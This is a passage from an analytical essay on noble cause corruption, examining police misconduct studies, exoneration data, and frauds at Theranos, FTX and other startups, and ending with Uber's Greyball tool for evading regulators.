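The higher purpose was nearly always a successful investigation. This does good if it frees someone from a violent pimp, but it also benefits the detective who runs the case. One detective described how to get around a rule against investigating tips from one's own informant. The detective would pass the tip to an officer in another region, who would enter it in the national database for the detective to find "coincidentally". The rule protects informants from overeager detectives, so breaking it mainly serves a detective who doesn't want to give up a case. The detectives gave their reasons in interviews,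 often after the event, so we can't tell whether they had these reasons in mind when they made their decisions.

Colleagues who disapproved could stop a detective from even considering breaking a rule. This happened in two cases, one about driving an undocumented sex worker alone and one about accepting a tanning-salon card from another. Loyens explains that detectives need their colleagues to back them up in future. In a third case, a detective wanted to let one or two undocumented women stay at a brothel if the owner explained how he had recruited them. She called the immigration service because labor inspectors and other police were there. She said that if they had not been there, she would have lied about how many women she had found, or not called at all.

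The inspectors had made it risky to break the rule but hadn't changed her mind about it. Another detective said he didn't call the immigration service when he was alone or with colleagues he trusted, so a colleague who shares the cause may be no check at all. But these are only three cases, and they rest on what detectives said they would have done. Loyens doesn't reveal which rules the detectives actually broke, in order to protect them.

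### Stealing cash and punching a suspect

Surveys cover far more officers, though they mostly measure what officers will tolerate in others. In *Police ethics and integrity*, Westmarland and Conway (2020) had 1,509 officers and support staff in a large British police force read ten short stories about misconduct. For most of the stories, participants rated from 1 to 5 how serious the conduct was and how likely they would be to report it.

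In one story, an officer searching the home of a suspected organized criminal pockets cash worth a day's pay. In another, two officers chase a man who was trying to break into a car. They wrestle him to the ground, get him under control, and then punch him in the stomach to punish him for running. The table shows how many people gave the highest rating to these stories and three others.

| Story | Very serious | Highly likely to report |
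|---|---|---|
| Taking a suspect's cash | 97% | 95% |
| Driving a drunk colleague home from a crash | 88% | 77% |
| Punching a caught suspect | 83% | 74% |
| Searching police records for a worried friend | 83% | 69% |
| Keeping a watch that a shop handed over by mistake | 63% | 46% |

About 320 more people were highly likely to report the theft than the punches. People seem to have judged the theft more harshly because the officer did it for himself. Sympathy for the victim can't explain the difference, since both victims were suspected criminals, and the one who lost his money was suspected of worse. The harm done can't explain it either, because a gangster will hardly miss a day's pay, while a punch in the stomach can injure someone badly.

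But the watch doesn't fit this explanation, because keeping it is pure greed. Fewer than half of those surveyed would have reported it, perhaps because the officer was off duty and the shop had made the mistake. Westmarland and Conway also point out that stealing the cash carries the heaviest criminal penalty of anything in the survey. And an officer who punches a man for running away may be acting more from bad temper than from a belief in justice.

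In the story with the clearest good motive, a mother fears that her daughter's new boyfriend is abusive, and a friend who works for the police looks him up in their records. People thought this was as serious as the punches but were less willing to report it.

Officers seem to have become more willing to report violence by colleagues. In Westmarland's 2005 survey of 275 officers, 53% said they would report a colleague for excessive force. Officers were still unlikely to do so in a survey of 520 that she and Michael Rowe published in 2016. A newer figure is 74%, but it isn't directly comparable because the sample includes support staff. Since 2014, a national code of ethics has also required police staff to report misconduct, so more of them may know the expected answer. The chief constable had endorsed the survey, and some respondents wrote that they doubted it was anonymous.

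None of these surveys measured how strongly people believed in the noble cause. *The noble cause*, the survey of sheriff's deputies described earlier, was the first systematic attempt to do so. It found no link between its measures of the noble cause and crime, and a positive but inconsistent relationship between those measures and deputies' opinions of their administrators. We can't tell from either result whether the deputies who believed most in the cause broke the most rules.

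### Lies about guilty people

Porter and Warrender (2009), in *A multivariate model of police deviance*, used case records to classify British cases as corruption, crime or misconduct. This classification helps separate the officer who sells information from the one who embellishes a confession. But it can include only cases that came to light, and an officer who profits from a crime leaves traces, such as money and angry accomplices, that an officer who lies for justice does not.

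New York's Mollen Commission, which the mayor set up in 1992 to investigate police corruption, described lying of the second sort. Its 1994 report found that officers often lied about how they had made arrests, especially for drugs and guns. If they had illegally searched a man and found a pistol, they would swear they had seen a bulge in his pocket. If they had illegally searched a car and found drugs, they would say the car had run a red light and the drugs were in plain view. One officer called this "doing God's work". The commission found that officers of all ranks saw little wrong with such lies.

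This is a purer example of noble cause corruption than the planted pistol, because the man was carrying a gun and the officer lies only about the search. But the commission also found officers who lied to hide their own thefts, or who made arrests near the end of a shift to earn overtime. A false report about a bulge in a pocket reads the same whichever of these motives the officer had.

### What exonerations can and cannot show

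Planting evidence is rarer in these accounts than lying about a search, but it can lead to many wrongful convictions. Weinstock Paredes (2023), in *Declaration of Jessica Weinstock-Paredes*, told a Florida court about sheriff's deputy Zachary Wester, who planted drugs during traffic stops. Judges threw out the convictions of nearly 90 people.

The National Registry of Exonerations, a university project, lists every known American case since 1989 in which officials cleared a convicted person after new evidence of innocence emerged. Gross, Possley and colleagues (2021) studied the first 2,400 cases in the registry for *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* and found that official misconduct had contributed to 54% of the convictions. Police committed misconduct in 35% of cases and prosecutors in 30%. The most common kind was concealing evidence that favored the defendant.

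More recent figures are higher. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counted misconduct in 104 of 147 exonerations, or 71%. The Registry reported 70 cases, or 72%, for 2025, according to Levy (2026) in *April 29; National Registry*.

This increase doesn't show that police are behaving worse. Murder convictions involve misconduct more often than convictions for other crimes, and homicides made up 58% of the exonerations in 2024, while murders were 38% of the first 2,400. Among these murder and homicide cases, the share with misconduct rose only from 72% to 79%. Among all other crimes it rose from 43% to 60%, but 17 of the 62 such cases in 2024 came from one Houston narcotics officer, Gerald Goines. Without his cases, the share is 44%. Many of the convictions are also decades old. Sandra Hemme, whom Missouri cleared in 2024, had falsely confessed to a murder in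 1980.

The figures also don't show how often police break rules in general. Gross and colleagues explain that measuring this would require detailed data on a representative sample of all convictions, which nobody has. Most defendants plead guilty, and those cases leave little record of what the police did. Covey (2013) thought the data were too limited even to show how often wrongful convictions happen or what usually causes them.

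An invented example shows how misleading the percentages could be. Suppose a state convicts 100,000 people, including 1,000 who are innocent. Police cheat in 20% of the innocent people's cases and 1% of the guilty people's. Courts later clear 10% of the innocent people whose cases involved cheating, because hidden evidence eventually turns up, but only 2% of the other innocent people.

| | Convicted | Police cheated | Cleared, police cheated | Cleared, no cheating |
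|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 16 |
| Guilty | 99,000 | 990 | 0 | 0 |

Misconduct appears in 20 of the 36 exonerations (56%), which is close to the Registry's figure. But police cheated in only 1,190 of the 100,000 cases (about 1.2%). The Registry could be missing misconduct that nobody uncovered, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the invented 1.2%.

In the example, 990 of the 1,190 people whom police cheated were guilty, and none of them appears among the exonerations. Exonerations therefore miss many cases of noble cause corruption, because an officer who frames a man she is sure is a killer will often be right, and then nobody will ever exonerate him. The man with the pistol in his pocket won't appear either. The Registry also doesn't count lies told to get a search warrant, since these don't bear on whether the defendant committed the crime. It would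 leave out the detective in Skitka and Houston's experiment, who lied to a magistrate about his informer, even if the defendant turned out to be innocent.

### Why they did it

Exoneration records seldom reveal a motive. In 1987 Ken Anderson, a Texas prosecutor, won the conviction of Michael Morton for his wife's murder. Anderson had hidden evidence that someone else had used her credit card after her death, and that the couple's three-year-old son had seen "a monster" kill her while his father was away. Morton spent 24 years in prison before DNA identified the killer, who had murdered another woman in the meantime. Gross and colleagues write that they don't know why Anderson hid the evidence, and that they wouldn't trust his answer if they asked him.

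They guess that police and prosecutors cheat against people they believe guilty far more often than they frame people they know are innocent. Anderson probably believed Morton was guilty, but they suspect he hid evidence routinely because it made his work easier and nobody stopped him.

The New York police who arrested Luis Rojas in 1990 probably also thought they had the right man. A witness had identified him as one of the gunmen in a fatal shooting, partly by his orange jacket. Officers then drove him in handcuffs to the scene, where the other witnesses were waiting. The next morning a detective put Rojas, who had been up all night, in a lineup with well-rested police cadets who had crew cuts. Witnesses picked him out. A court convicted him of murder in 1992, and he was exonerated six years later.

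No one took a bribe in the Rojas case. But a detective who rigs a lineup to convict a murderer does the same thing as one who rigs it to get home sooner. The two would act differently from each other only if they began to doubt that Rojas was guilty.

### Rampart and Ronald Watts

In some scandals the greedy motive is easier to see. Rafael Pérez belonged to an anti-gang unit in the Rampart division of the Los Angeles police. In 1996 he and his partner shot Javier Ovando, an unarmed young man, then put a gun beside him and testified that he had attacked them. The shooting left Ovando paralyzed, and he received a 23-year sentence. Pérez revealed the truth only in 1999, after investigators caught him stealing cocaine from an evidence room and he agreed to talk in return for a lighter sentence. He described officers framing gang members and lying in court, and judges eventually overturned more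 than 100 convictions.

At his sentencing, Pérez said that members of the unit had come to think the ends justified the means. If so, he may have followed the path described earlier, from framing "real villains" to ordinary crime. But he said this after his arrest, when he had a strong reason to present himself as a good officer who had gone too far. Planting the gun beside Ovando doesn't support his account, because it protected two officers who had shot an unarmed man. Pérez framed gang members, covered up a shooting and stole cocaine, and these acts call for different explanations.

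The case of Ronald Watts, a Chicago police sergeant, is much simpler. Prison Legal News' *Report Shows Official Misconduct Responsible for More than Half of Exonerations* describes him as planting drugs on people to extort money from them. In 2008 he stopped George Almond in a public housing complex and asked for money. When Almond said he didn't have much, Watts arrested him and produced several small bags of heroin, according to *Government corruption and negligence drive most wrongful convictions, report finds* (2020). Almond thought he had little chance of proving the drugs weren't his, so he pleaded guilty and spent 16 months in prison.

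Courts have since cleared more than 200 people whom Watts and his team framed. These cases dominate the exoneration figures for some years. The Charles Smith Blog's *April 14* (2026) reports, citing the Registry, that 99 of the 105 people cleared of drug crimes in 2022 were from Cook County, which includes Chicago. A researcher who treated planted drugs as a sign of noble cause corruption would have included all the Watts cases, even though Watts was running a protection racket.

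Watts could do this for years partly because the noble cause gave him cover. A sergeant who keeps arresting people for heroin in a housing complex with a drug problem looks like a dedicated officer, and a judge choosing between his word and a suspect's will usually believe him. In the earlier table's terms, the good cause was a pretext for Watts. Some of the officers who helped him may have believed in it, but we can't tell which from a count of overturned convictions.

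### Targets, loyalty and weak supervision

Most police officers presumably think most of the people they arrest are guilty. If so, that belief alone can't explain why some officers cheat and others don't. Something else must differ between them, and there are three obvious candidates.

Officers may also break rules to improve their arrest and conviction figures. Jon Burge, a Chicago commander whose officers tortured suspects into confessing, was promoted because his unit solved so many cases. Joyce Gilchrist, a police chemist in Oklahoma City who gave false evidence about hair and blood, was named the department's civilian employee of the year. An officer who cared only about such figures would break rules whenever doing so improved them, whether or not she thought the suspect was guilty. Some of Loyens's detectives don't fit this explanation well. They were willing to give up easy arrests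 by letting undocumented workers go, in order to learn more about the people exploiting them.

Loyalty is better at explaining silence. Many people knew what Burge's unit was doing. In 1982 the medical director of the county jail wrote to the police superintendent about a prisoner with burns and bruises who said officers had given him electric shocks. The superintendent passed the letter to the chief prosecutor, and nothing happened. But if loyalty were the only reason for silence, officers would be as reluctant to report a colleague who steals as one who is violent, and Westmarland and Conway's respondents were much readier to report the thief. So officers' silence seems to depend on what a colleague did and why, as well as on loyalty.

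Weak supervision is the best-supported explanation. The detectives Loyens studied bent rules, or thought about it, when nobody who disapproved could see them. Gross and colleagues blame poor leadership, a lack of resources, and practices that permit or reward misconduct, and they found that departments seldom disciplined the officials responsible. In Chicago, they counted 52 exonerations that involved violent interrogations and false confessions. The unit run by Burge, the worst offender, conducted fewer than half of these interrogations. Other officers had learned they could get away with the practice, and 13 of the interrogations took place after the department had fired Burge.

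Weak supervision also gave Watts his opportunity, so it can't explain why one unsupervised officer robs drug dealers while another lies to convict them. Belief in the cause may explain that difference, and it may also explain why a superior tolerates the misconduct. Gross and colleagues think that the officials who tolerated Burge assumed his victims were guilty, wanted murder convictions and didn't worry about how they got them. If so, belief in the cause was one reason supervision was weak, and treating the two as competing explanations understates the effect of belief.

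To separate the effect of belief from that of targets and supervisors, researchers could ask officers in many units how strongly they believe in the noble cause, then follow their disciplinary records for several years. Officers in the same unit share targets and supervisors, so these couldn't explain why believers were disciplined more often than others in their unit. The records would still miss misconduct that colleagues didn't report, and units full of believers might leave the most unreported.

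## Fraud at Theranos and FTX

It is usually hard to find out why a police officer broke a rule. There is much more evidence about the motives of Elizabeth Holmes of Theranos and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX, including private messages, recorded interviews and days of testimony. Both said their companies would do enormous good, both owned large stakes in them, and juries convicted both of fraud.

### What Theranos claimed

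Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at age 19. She wanted to run laboratory tests cheaply on a few drops of blood from a finger, so that people would learn they were ill early enough to be treated. In a 2014 talk she described a world where nobody would have to say goodbye too soon.

The lies began well before Theranos was testing patients. In 2010, when the company was trying to win over the pharmacy chain Walgreens, Holmes sent Walgreens reports that appeared to come from the drug companies Pfizer and Schering-Plough but that Theranos had written itself. Holmes admitted at her trial that she had added the drug companies' logos, and said she wished she had done it differently.

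Theranos started testing Walgreens customers in September 2013. According to a 2018 complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the company's own analyzer performed only about 12 of the more than 200 tests it offered. For the rest, Theranos used other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had altered to accept tiny samples. Visiting investors might have a finger pricked and watch an employee put the blood into a Theranos device, without learning that the laboratory would run the test on another company's machine.

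The SEC also accused Holmes of lying about the business. She told investors that Theranos would take in more than $100 million in 2014, but its revenue from operations that year was little more than $100,000. She also told them that the American military was using Theranos devices in Afghanistan, which it never did. Theranos raised more than $700 million this way. By 2014 investors valued the company at about $9 billion, and Holmes owned about half of it.

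Patients relied on the results. One woman testified that a Theranos test had indicated she was losing her pregnancy, but she went on to have a healthy baby. In 2016 Theranos voided two years of results from its own machines.

### The employees who objected

Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory's director, testified that he had asked Holmes to delay the 2013 launch because the tests weren't ready. She went ahead, and he resigned the following year.

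Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz were recent graduates who worked in the laboratory. Cheung saw the company's machines fail quality checks and colleagues discard inconvenient data points as outliers until the machines passed. She took her concerns to Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's president and Holmes's boyfriend at the time, who questioned whether she was qualified to raise them. Shultz wrote to Holmes in April 2014. Balwani replied scornfully that he was answering only because Shultz's grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, was on the board. Both employees soon quit.

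Tyler Shultz later became a source for John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose first article about Theranos appeared in October 2015. Before it came out, the company's lawyers confronted Shultz at his grandfather's house and pressed him to sign a statement. He refused, and his family spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. Cheung received a threatening letter from the same law firm at an address she thought nobody knew. She still wrote to the federal agency that oversees laboratories, and its inspectors found problems that put patients in "immediate jeopardy".

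The attempts to silence Cheung and Shultz are poor evidence about motive, because either a swindler or someone who sincerely thought the two were about to ruin a lifesaving invention would have made them. The attempts do show that Holmes and Balwani had heard specific warnings from people who had worked with the machines.

### The verdicts on Holmes and Balwani

In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of three counts of wire fraud and one of conspiracy, all for defrauding investors. It acquitted her of defrauding patients and could not agree on three other counts. A separate jury convicted Balwani on all 12 counts, including those about patients. The judge sentenced Holmes to 11 years and 3 months and Balwani to nearly 13 years.

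In 2025, an appeals court upheld both convictions and an order to repay investors $452 million, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026). The Supreme Court has since refused to hear Balwani's case, Law360 reports in *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*. Holmes applied for a commutation in 2025, and the request was still pending in January 2026, according to ABC News. She is due to move to a halfway house in Texas in August 2027, and WPXI's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will transfer to halfway house in 2027* (2026) gives her scheduled release date as February 22, 2030.

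### Why Holmes did it

Holmes testified over seven days. She said she had believed in the technology and that investors cared about what the company could become, rather than what it could do that month. She said she had hidden the altered machines because the alterations were a trade secret that bigger companies would copy. She also accused Balwani of abusing and controlling her, which he denied. Since going to prison, she has continued to deny fraud. In a 2025 interview with *People* magazine, she said that Theranos had failed but that failure wasn't fraud, and that she was still working on medical inventions.

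Holmes's social media posts don't help answer this question. *Elizabeth Holmes's Social Media Feed Hits Different* (Novak, 2026) reports that her husband has run her X account since she went to prison.

The trade secret explanation accounts for little of Theranos's deception. It might justify keeping quiet about how the company had altered a Siemens machine, but not putting Pfizer's logo on a report or telling investors to expect nearly a thousand times the real revenue.

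Pretext is the hardest of the three readings set out earlier to reconcile with the fact that Holmes never sold any of her shares. Her stake was worth about $4.5 billion on paper, and someone who knew the company was a sham and wanted to get rich would have tried to sell. But selling might have alarmed investors, and she had more than money to gain, since magazines were putting her on their covers and comparing her to Steve Jobs.

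The launch is the best test of Holmes's motives, because the mission and the company's interests conflicted. When her laboratory director said the tests weren't ready, a founder who cared mainly about patients had a strong reason to wait, but waiting would have put the Walgreens deal at risk. Holmes launched, which counts against the view that her motives were pure. She could have told herself that a few bad results now were acceptable if the company saved many more people later, but someone protecting her company would also want to believe that.

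Holmes's belief that success would save lives seems most likely to have removed an inhibition. She wanted to succeed, and the belief made it easier to lie. The prosecution gave a simpler explanation in its closing argument, that she "chose fraud over business failure" when Theranos was running out of money. This fits the pattern in the experiments on failing projects, except that Holmes could hide her results and Staw's students couldn't.

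### How FTX spent its customers' money

Bankman-Fried said his mission was to make as much money as possible and give nearly all of it away. As a student he had met William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and time can do the most good. He took a job at a trading firm and gave away about half his salary. In 2017 he started his own trading firm, Alameda Research, and in 2019 he cofounded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

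Under FTX's terms of service, customers' assets remained their own. Regulators and trial witnesses later described how the money left anyway.

1. In its early days FTX had no bank account of its own for dollar deposits, so customers wired money to accounts that Alameda controlled. Alameda could spend it.
2. In July 2019 FTX's programmers changed the exchange's code so that Alameda's balance could fall below zero. In effect, Alameda could borrow from other customers without asking them. On the same day, Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that Alameda's account was like everyone else's. Its credit limit eventually reached $65 billion.
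3. When cryptocurrency prices crashed in mid-2022, Alameda's lenders asked for their money back. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had dated Bankman-Fried, testified that he told her to repay them with FTX customers' money.
4. One lender wanted to see Alameda's accounts. Ellison prepared seven alternative versions, and Bankman-Fried chose one that hid about $10 billion that Alameda had taken from FTX.
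5. In November 2022 a news report about Alameda's finances frightened customers into withdrawing their money. Bankman-Fried wrote that FTX could cover everything it held for them. It couldn't, and it filed for bankruptcy that week.

A jury convicted FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried on all seven counts in 2023, and the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, sentenced him to 25 years in 2024. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026).

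Bankman-Fried appealed, partly because the judge had excluded evidence that his investments were sound and that customers could eventually have been repaid. The appeals court rejected the appeal in June 2026, holding that he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return" it, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports that he applied for a presidential pardon the same week. In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, which he called a "crushing fine", according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

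The court's reasoning would also apply to noble cause corruption. A founder who takes customers' money for a good purpose and expects to return it has still committed fraud.

### Nobody in a position to say no

John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, had managed what was left of Enron. He told the bankruptcy court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Many companies in the group had never held a board meeting, and FTX had no accurate list of its own bank accounts. Employees asked for payments in an online chat, and supervisors approved them with emojis.

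Matt Huang testified that his firm, Paradigm, invested $278 million in FTX even though Bankman-Fried had resisted having investors on the board.

Theranos appeared to have much better oversight, with two former secretaries of state among its directors. But the directors couldn't have removed Holmes against her will, because she held almost all the voting rights.

### Bankman-Fried's view of rules and gambles

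Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by how much well-being they produce. She said he thought that attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" on utilitarian grounds didn't work, and that the only rule that mattered was to do whatever would produce the most good. She also said that working with him had made her more willing to lie and steal.

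Ellison had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to blame her boss's philosophy. But some of her testimony matches what he had already said in public.

She testified that he would happily flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world more than twice as good. In March 2022, months before FTX collapsed, the economist Tyler Cowen had asked him on a podcast about a similar game, with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of losing everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play, provided that the new worlds really added to the total value, and that he would keep playing.

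Each round multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so a person who cares only about expected value should never stop. After ten rounds the expected value has risen by about 22%. The chance that anything is left is

0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.0012

or about 1 in 840. The whole of the average comes from that one case, in which the world is 1,024 times as good. When Cowen suggested that this policy leads to ruin, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

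His charitable aims made such gambles more attractive. Someone who spends money on himself gets little from a second billion dollars, so he shouldn't risk the first to win it, but a donor may think the second billion would save nearly as many lives as the first. Bankman-Fried had made this argument publicly, and it is at least coherent as advice about one's own money. This is the clearest way a mission could have contributed to FTX's collapse, and it doesn't depend on self-deception.

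The argument doesn't justify using customers' money, even for a strict utilitarian, who would have to count the savings that customers stood to lose and the damage to every cause associated with him. He would also have to ask whether he was estimating the odds honestly. At the sentencing, Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried regretted making a bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught.

### "Mostly a front"

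A few days after the bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried exchanged messages with Vox reporter Kelsey Piper. She asked if the "ethics stuff" had been mostly a front. He said yes, then added that it wasn't all of it, but it was a lot. He also wrote about a "dumb game" in which people say the right things so that everyone will like them.

The message doesn't make clear what the front was. It could have been his concern for the world, which would support the pretext reading. But it could also have been his respect for ordinary rules, because Piper had reminded him of an earlier interview in which he told her that people shouldn't do unethical things for the greater good, and he now disowned that answer. In that case, the message agrees with Ellison's testimony and supports the motive reading. He later said he had meant the gestures that companies make for good publicity, but by then he was trying to repair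 his reputation.

Other evidence about whether Bankman-Fried's altruism was sincere is also mixed. He was giving away much of his salary years before he had customers to deceive, which is hard to explain if he invented his altruism to sell FTX. But according to Neumeister, the appeals court wrote that he had treated FTX as his "own personal piggy bank" and had spent customers' money on real estate, political contributions and investments. Kaplan thought Bankman-Fried wanted power and influence.

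The spending doesn't settle the matter. The FTX Future Fund, his main charitable project, had committed about $160 million in grants by September 2022, equal to 2% of what customers lost. That looks damning, but a person who plans to give his fortune away later has a reason to invest first. Some of the political money supported a candidate for Congress who campaigned on preventing pandemics. And $500 million went into the AI company Anthropic, an investment that could have appealed to someone worried about AI or to someone who wanted to make money. (The bankruptcy estate later sold the stake for about $1.3 billion.)

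Removed inhibition again seems the most plausible reading, though for a different reason than with Holmes. If Ellison is right, Bankman-Fried thought that lying and stealing were not wrong in themselves. This belief would free him to lie for any purpose, including his own power, even if he didn't know which purpose he was serving.

The case is stronger for Ellison herself. As the exchange was collapsing, she wrote to Bankman-Fried that she had been dreading this day for a long time and that it felt good to get it over with. So she had accepted his arguments enough to send out false accounts, but she was still uncomfortable about it.

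### How a mission disarms scrutiny

Holmes and Bankman-Fried both depended on outsiders who could have asked harder questions. Some of them shared the founder's goal and wanted the company's claims to be true. James Mattis, a general who later became secretary of defense, testified that he had hoped Theranos devices could help treat wounded troops. He joined the board and invested $85,000 of his own money. He did not know that Theranos relied on other manufacturers' machines.

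A mission also makes critics look petty or malicious. George Shultz initially sided with Holmes over his grandson. At Alameda, several senior colleagues fell out with Bankman-Fried in 2018 and left. *Time* later reported that some of them had warned leading effective altruists about his conduct, but he still became one of the movement's biggest donors.

Grant recipients needed the money, which gave them a reason not to investigate. They also thought it was doing good, so accepting it felt less like a conflict of interest. Bankman-Fried's family foundation gave grants to news organizations too, including ProPublica and the section of Vox where Piper worked. Piper still published his messages, so a grant doesn't always stop journalists from reporting on the donor.

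Reporters sometimes repeated the founders' claims to the public. In 2014, Roger Parloff wrote an admiring cover story about Holmes for *Fortune*, and Theranos then showed it to investors. After Carreyrou's article, Parloff published a detailed account of how Holmes had misled him.

The mission does not explain all of this. Lisa Peterson, who handled a $100 million investment in Theranos for the family of Betsy DeVos, testified that she did not check further partly because she feared losing the chance to invest, a fear that any sought-after deal can produce. Bernard Madoff deceived wealthy clients for decades by offering steady returns and an air of exclusivity, without appealing to a good cause. Grant recipients couldn't see FTX's books, and professional investors who could have demanded to see them lost $1.7 billion.

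Some checks on Theranos took little effort. Google's venture capital arm considered investing and sent an employee to get a blood test at Walgreens. The staff there wanted to draw blood from a vein, although Theranos was famous for saying it didn't need to, and the fund didn't invest.

### Frauds with and without a mission

Other founders with admirable aims have lied. Trevor Milton founded Nikola to replace diesel trucks with battery and hydrogen ones. The company released a video of a truck that seemed to be driving under its own power but was rolling down a hill. Milton made tens of millions of dollars from Nikola's stock before the truth came out. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2022, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

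Charlie Javice founded Frank to help students apply for financial aid. When JPMorgan Chase was considering buying the company, she claimed it had more than four million users, though it had fewer than 300,000. She paid a data scientist $18,000 to create fake data for the rest, and JPMorgan bought Frank for $175 million. The idea that the good cause was a pretext fits this lie better than it fits anything Holmes said, because inventing users to sell the company did not help students.

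Founders with no lofty purpose have told much the same lies.

| Company | What it offered | What the founder did | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | Early detection of disease | Lied about technology and revenue | Over 11 years |
| FTX | Cryptocurrency trading to fund charity | Took customers' deposits | 25 years |
| Nikola | Cleaner trucks | Lied about technology | 4 years, then a pardon |
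| Frank | Help with paying for college | Invented customers | Over 7 years |
| HeadSpin | Software for testing phone apps | Inflated revenue | 18 months |
| Slync | Software for managing freight | Lied to investors and took company money | 20 years |

Manish Lachwani could inflate HeadSpin's revenue because investors wanted rapid growth and couldn't easily check his figures. He didn't need to believe he was saving lives. Christopher Kirchner of Slync spent company money on a private jet. Holmes and Bankman-Fried faced similar temptations, so the mission may explain less about their lies than it first appears to.

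Theranos and FTX were much larger frauds than HeadSpin and Slync. Perhaps a grand mission attracts more money, so there is more to lose. But adding Enron and Madoff to the comparison would suggest the opposite, that frauds without a grand mission are larger.

### Why failures can't show that a mission raises the risk

These cases show that a founder with a good cause can still commit fraud. Finding out whether a good cause makes fraud more likely would require comparing them with honest companies, and the table includes none.

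Let m be the share of fraudulent startups that had a lofty mission, and b the share of all startups that have one. The odds of fraud at a mission-driven startup, relative to the odds at any other, are

[m / (1 − m)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Suppose m is 60%.

| Share of all startups with a mission (b) | Odds of fraud at mission-driven startups, relative to others |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6 times as high |
| 60% | The same |
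| 80% | About 0.4 times as high |

So the same fraud convictions could mean that a mission multiplies the odds of fraud by six or cuts them by more than half. There doesn't seem to be a good estimate of b. Founders claim to be changing the world so often that b may be closer to 80% than to 20%.

We don't really know m either. Fraud by a founder who seemed saintly makes a better story than fraud by a seller of freight software, so an estimate of m based on well-known cases is probably too high. But if a mission makes people scrutinize a company less, mission-driven frauds will escape detection more often, and an estimate based on convictions will be too low. People also decide which companies had a mission after they know how those companies turned out. HeadSpin, for example, helped engineers fix faulty apps, and a persuasive founder could have presented that as a service to humanity.

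A better study would start with every startup that raised money in certain years. Researchers would classify each startup as mission-driven or ordinary from its original pitch to investors, without knowing what happened to the company, and then count later fraud judgments in each group. Because fraud is rare, they would need a large sample. If courts eventually found fraud at 0.5% of ordinary startups and 1% of mission-driven ones, the researchers would need about 4,700 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would still miss any founder who lied about a product and then got it to work before anyone checked.

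## Uber's defiance of taxi regulation

Holmes and Bankman-Fried are easy to condemn partly because their companies collapsed. Uber also broke laws, in cities around the world, but it survived, and many of those cities later changed their rules to allow what it was doing. Its supporters can argue that the rules were bad and that somebody had to break them.

### Launching without permission

Travis Kalanick and Garrett Camp founded Uber in San Francisco in 2009. Its app matches passengers with nearby drivers, and Uber takes a share of each fare. Most large cities already regulated taxis. Barry and Pollman (2016) explain in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* that a cab often needed a special license, that cities issued very few, and that fares often followed a rigid formula. In New York, a license for one cab sold for more than $1 million in 2013. A safety certificate alone would not be worth that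 much, so the price shows how well the cap on licenses protected existing license holders.

Kalanick argued that such rules served taxi companies at passengers' expense. At a conference in 2014 he compared Uber to a political candidate running against "an asshole named Taxi". His spokeswoman later described taxis as "an industry where competition had been historically outlawed". In 2015 he gave employees a list of 14 company values, which included "principled confrontation". (It also included "always be hustlin'", which is harder to mistake for a principle.)

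Some taxi rules, such as those on insurance and criminal records, protected passengers. Uber's lobbyists asked officials to relax background checks on drivers, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. So the company was fighting rules that protected passengers as well as rules that kept out competitors.

Uber usually launched first and dealt with the regulators afterward. In 2014 a consultant asked for guidance on starting in Poland. Mark MacGann, then Uber's chief lobbyist in Europe, replied that there were no case studies. He said that "basically Uber launches", and then a regulatory and legal storm follows.

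Uber launched in Portland, Oregon, on December 5, 2014, without permits. The city ordered it to stop and sued. Uber left on December 21. In April 2015 the city let it return under temporary rules, which the council replaced with permanent ones that December.

### Greyball

During those two weeks in December, Portland's inspectors tried to catch Uber drivers by booking rides. One swore in an affidavit that drivers canceled all four rides the inspector booked outside a concert hall within half an hour.

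In March 2017, the *New York Times* revealed that Uber employees were using Greyball, a tool for blocking users the company didn't want to serve, on officials. To identify officials, employees drew a digital boundary around government offices and looked for people inside it who kept opening and closing the app. They also checked whether users' credit cards came from somewhere like a police credit union, searched social media, and visited shops to look up the numbers of cheap phones that officials might buy for stings. Tagged users saw a false version of the app, with cars that didn't exist or no cars at all. If a driver accepted a tagged user's request by mistake, Uber could phone the driver to end the ride.

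Uber first defended Greyball as protection against people who might attack drivers and "opponents who collude with officials on secret 'stings'". Uber drivers did need protection, since taxi drivers had beaten some of them. But in Portland, Uber admitted tagging 17 accounts, and the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that 16 belonged to government officials. Uber blocked all 29 ride requests from the three tagged users who tried to book.

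Portland then had to work out whether Uber had kept doing this after its service became legal. Inspectors had carried out more than 3,500 checks on taxis and ride-hailing cars since April 2015. They booked some of the cars through the apps, which could have identified them as inspectors, and approached others at the airport without using an app. The two groups failed at similar rates and for similar reasons, whereas the booked cars should have done better if Uber had been sending inspectors its best drivers.

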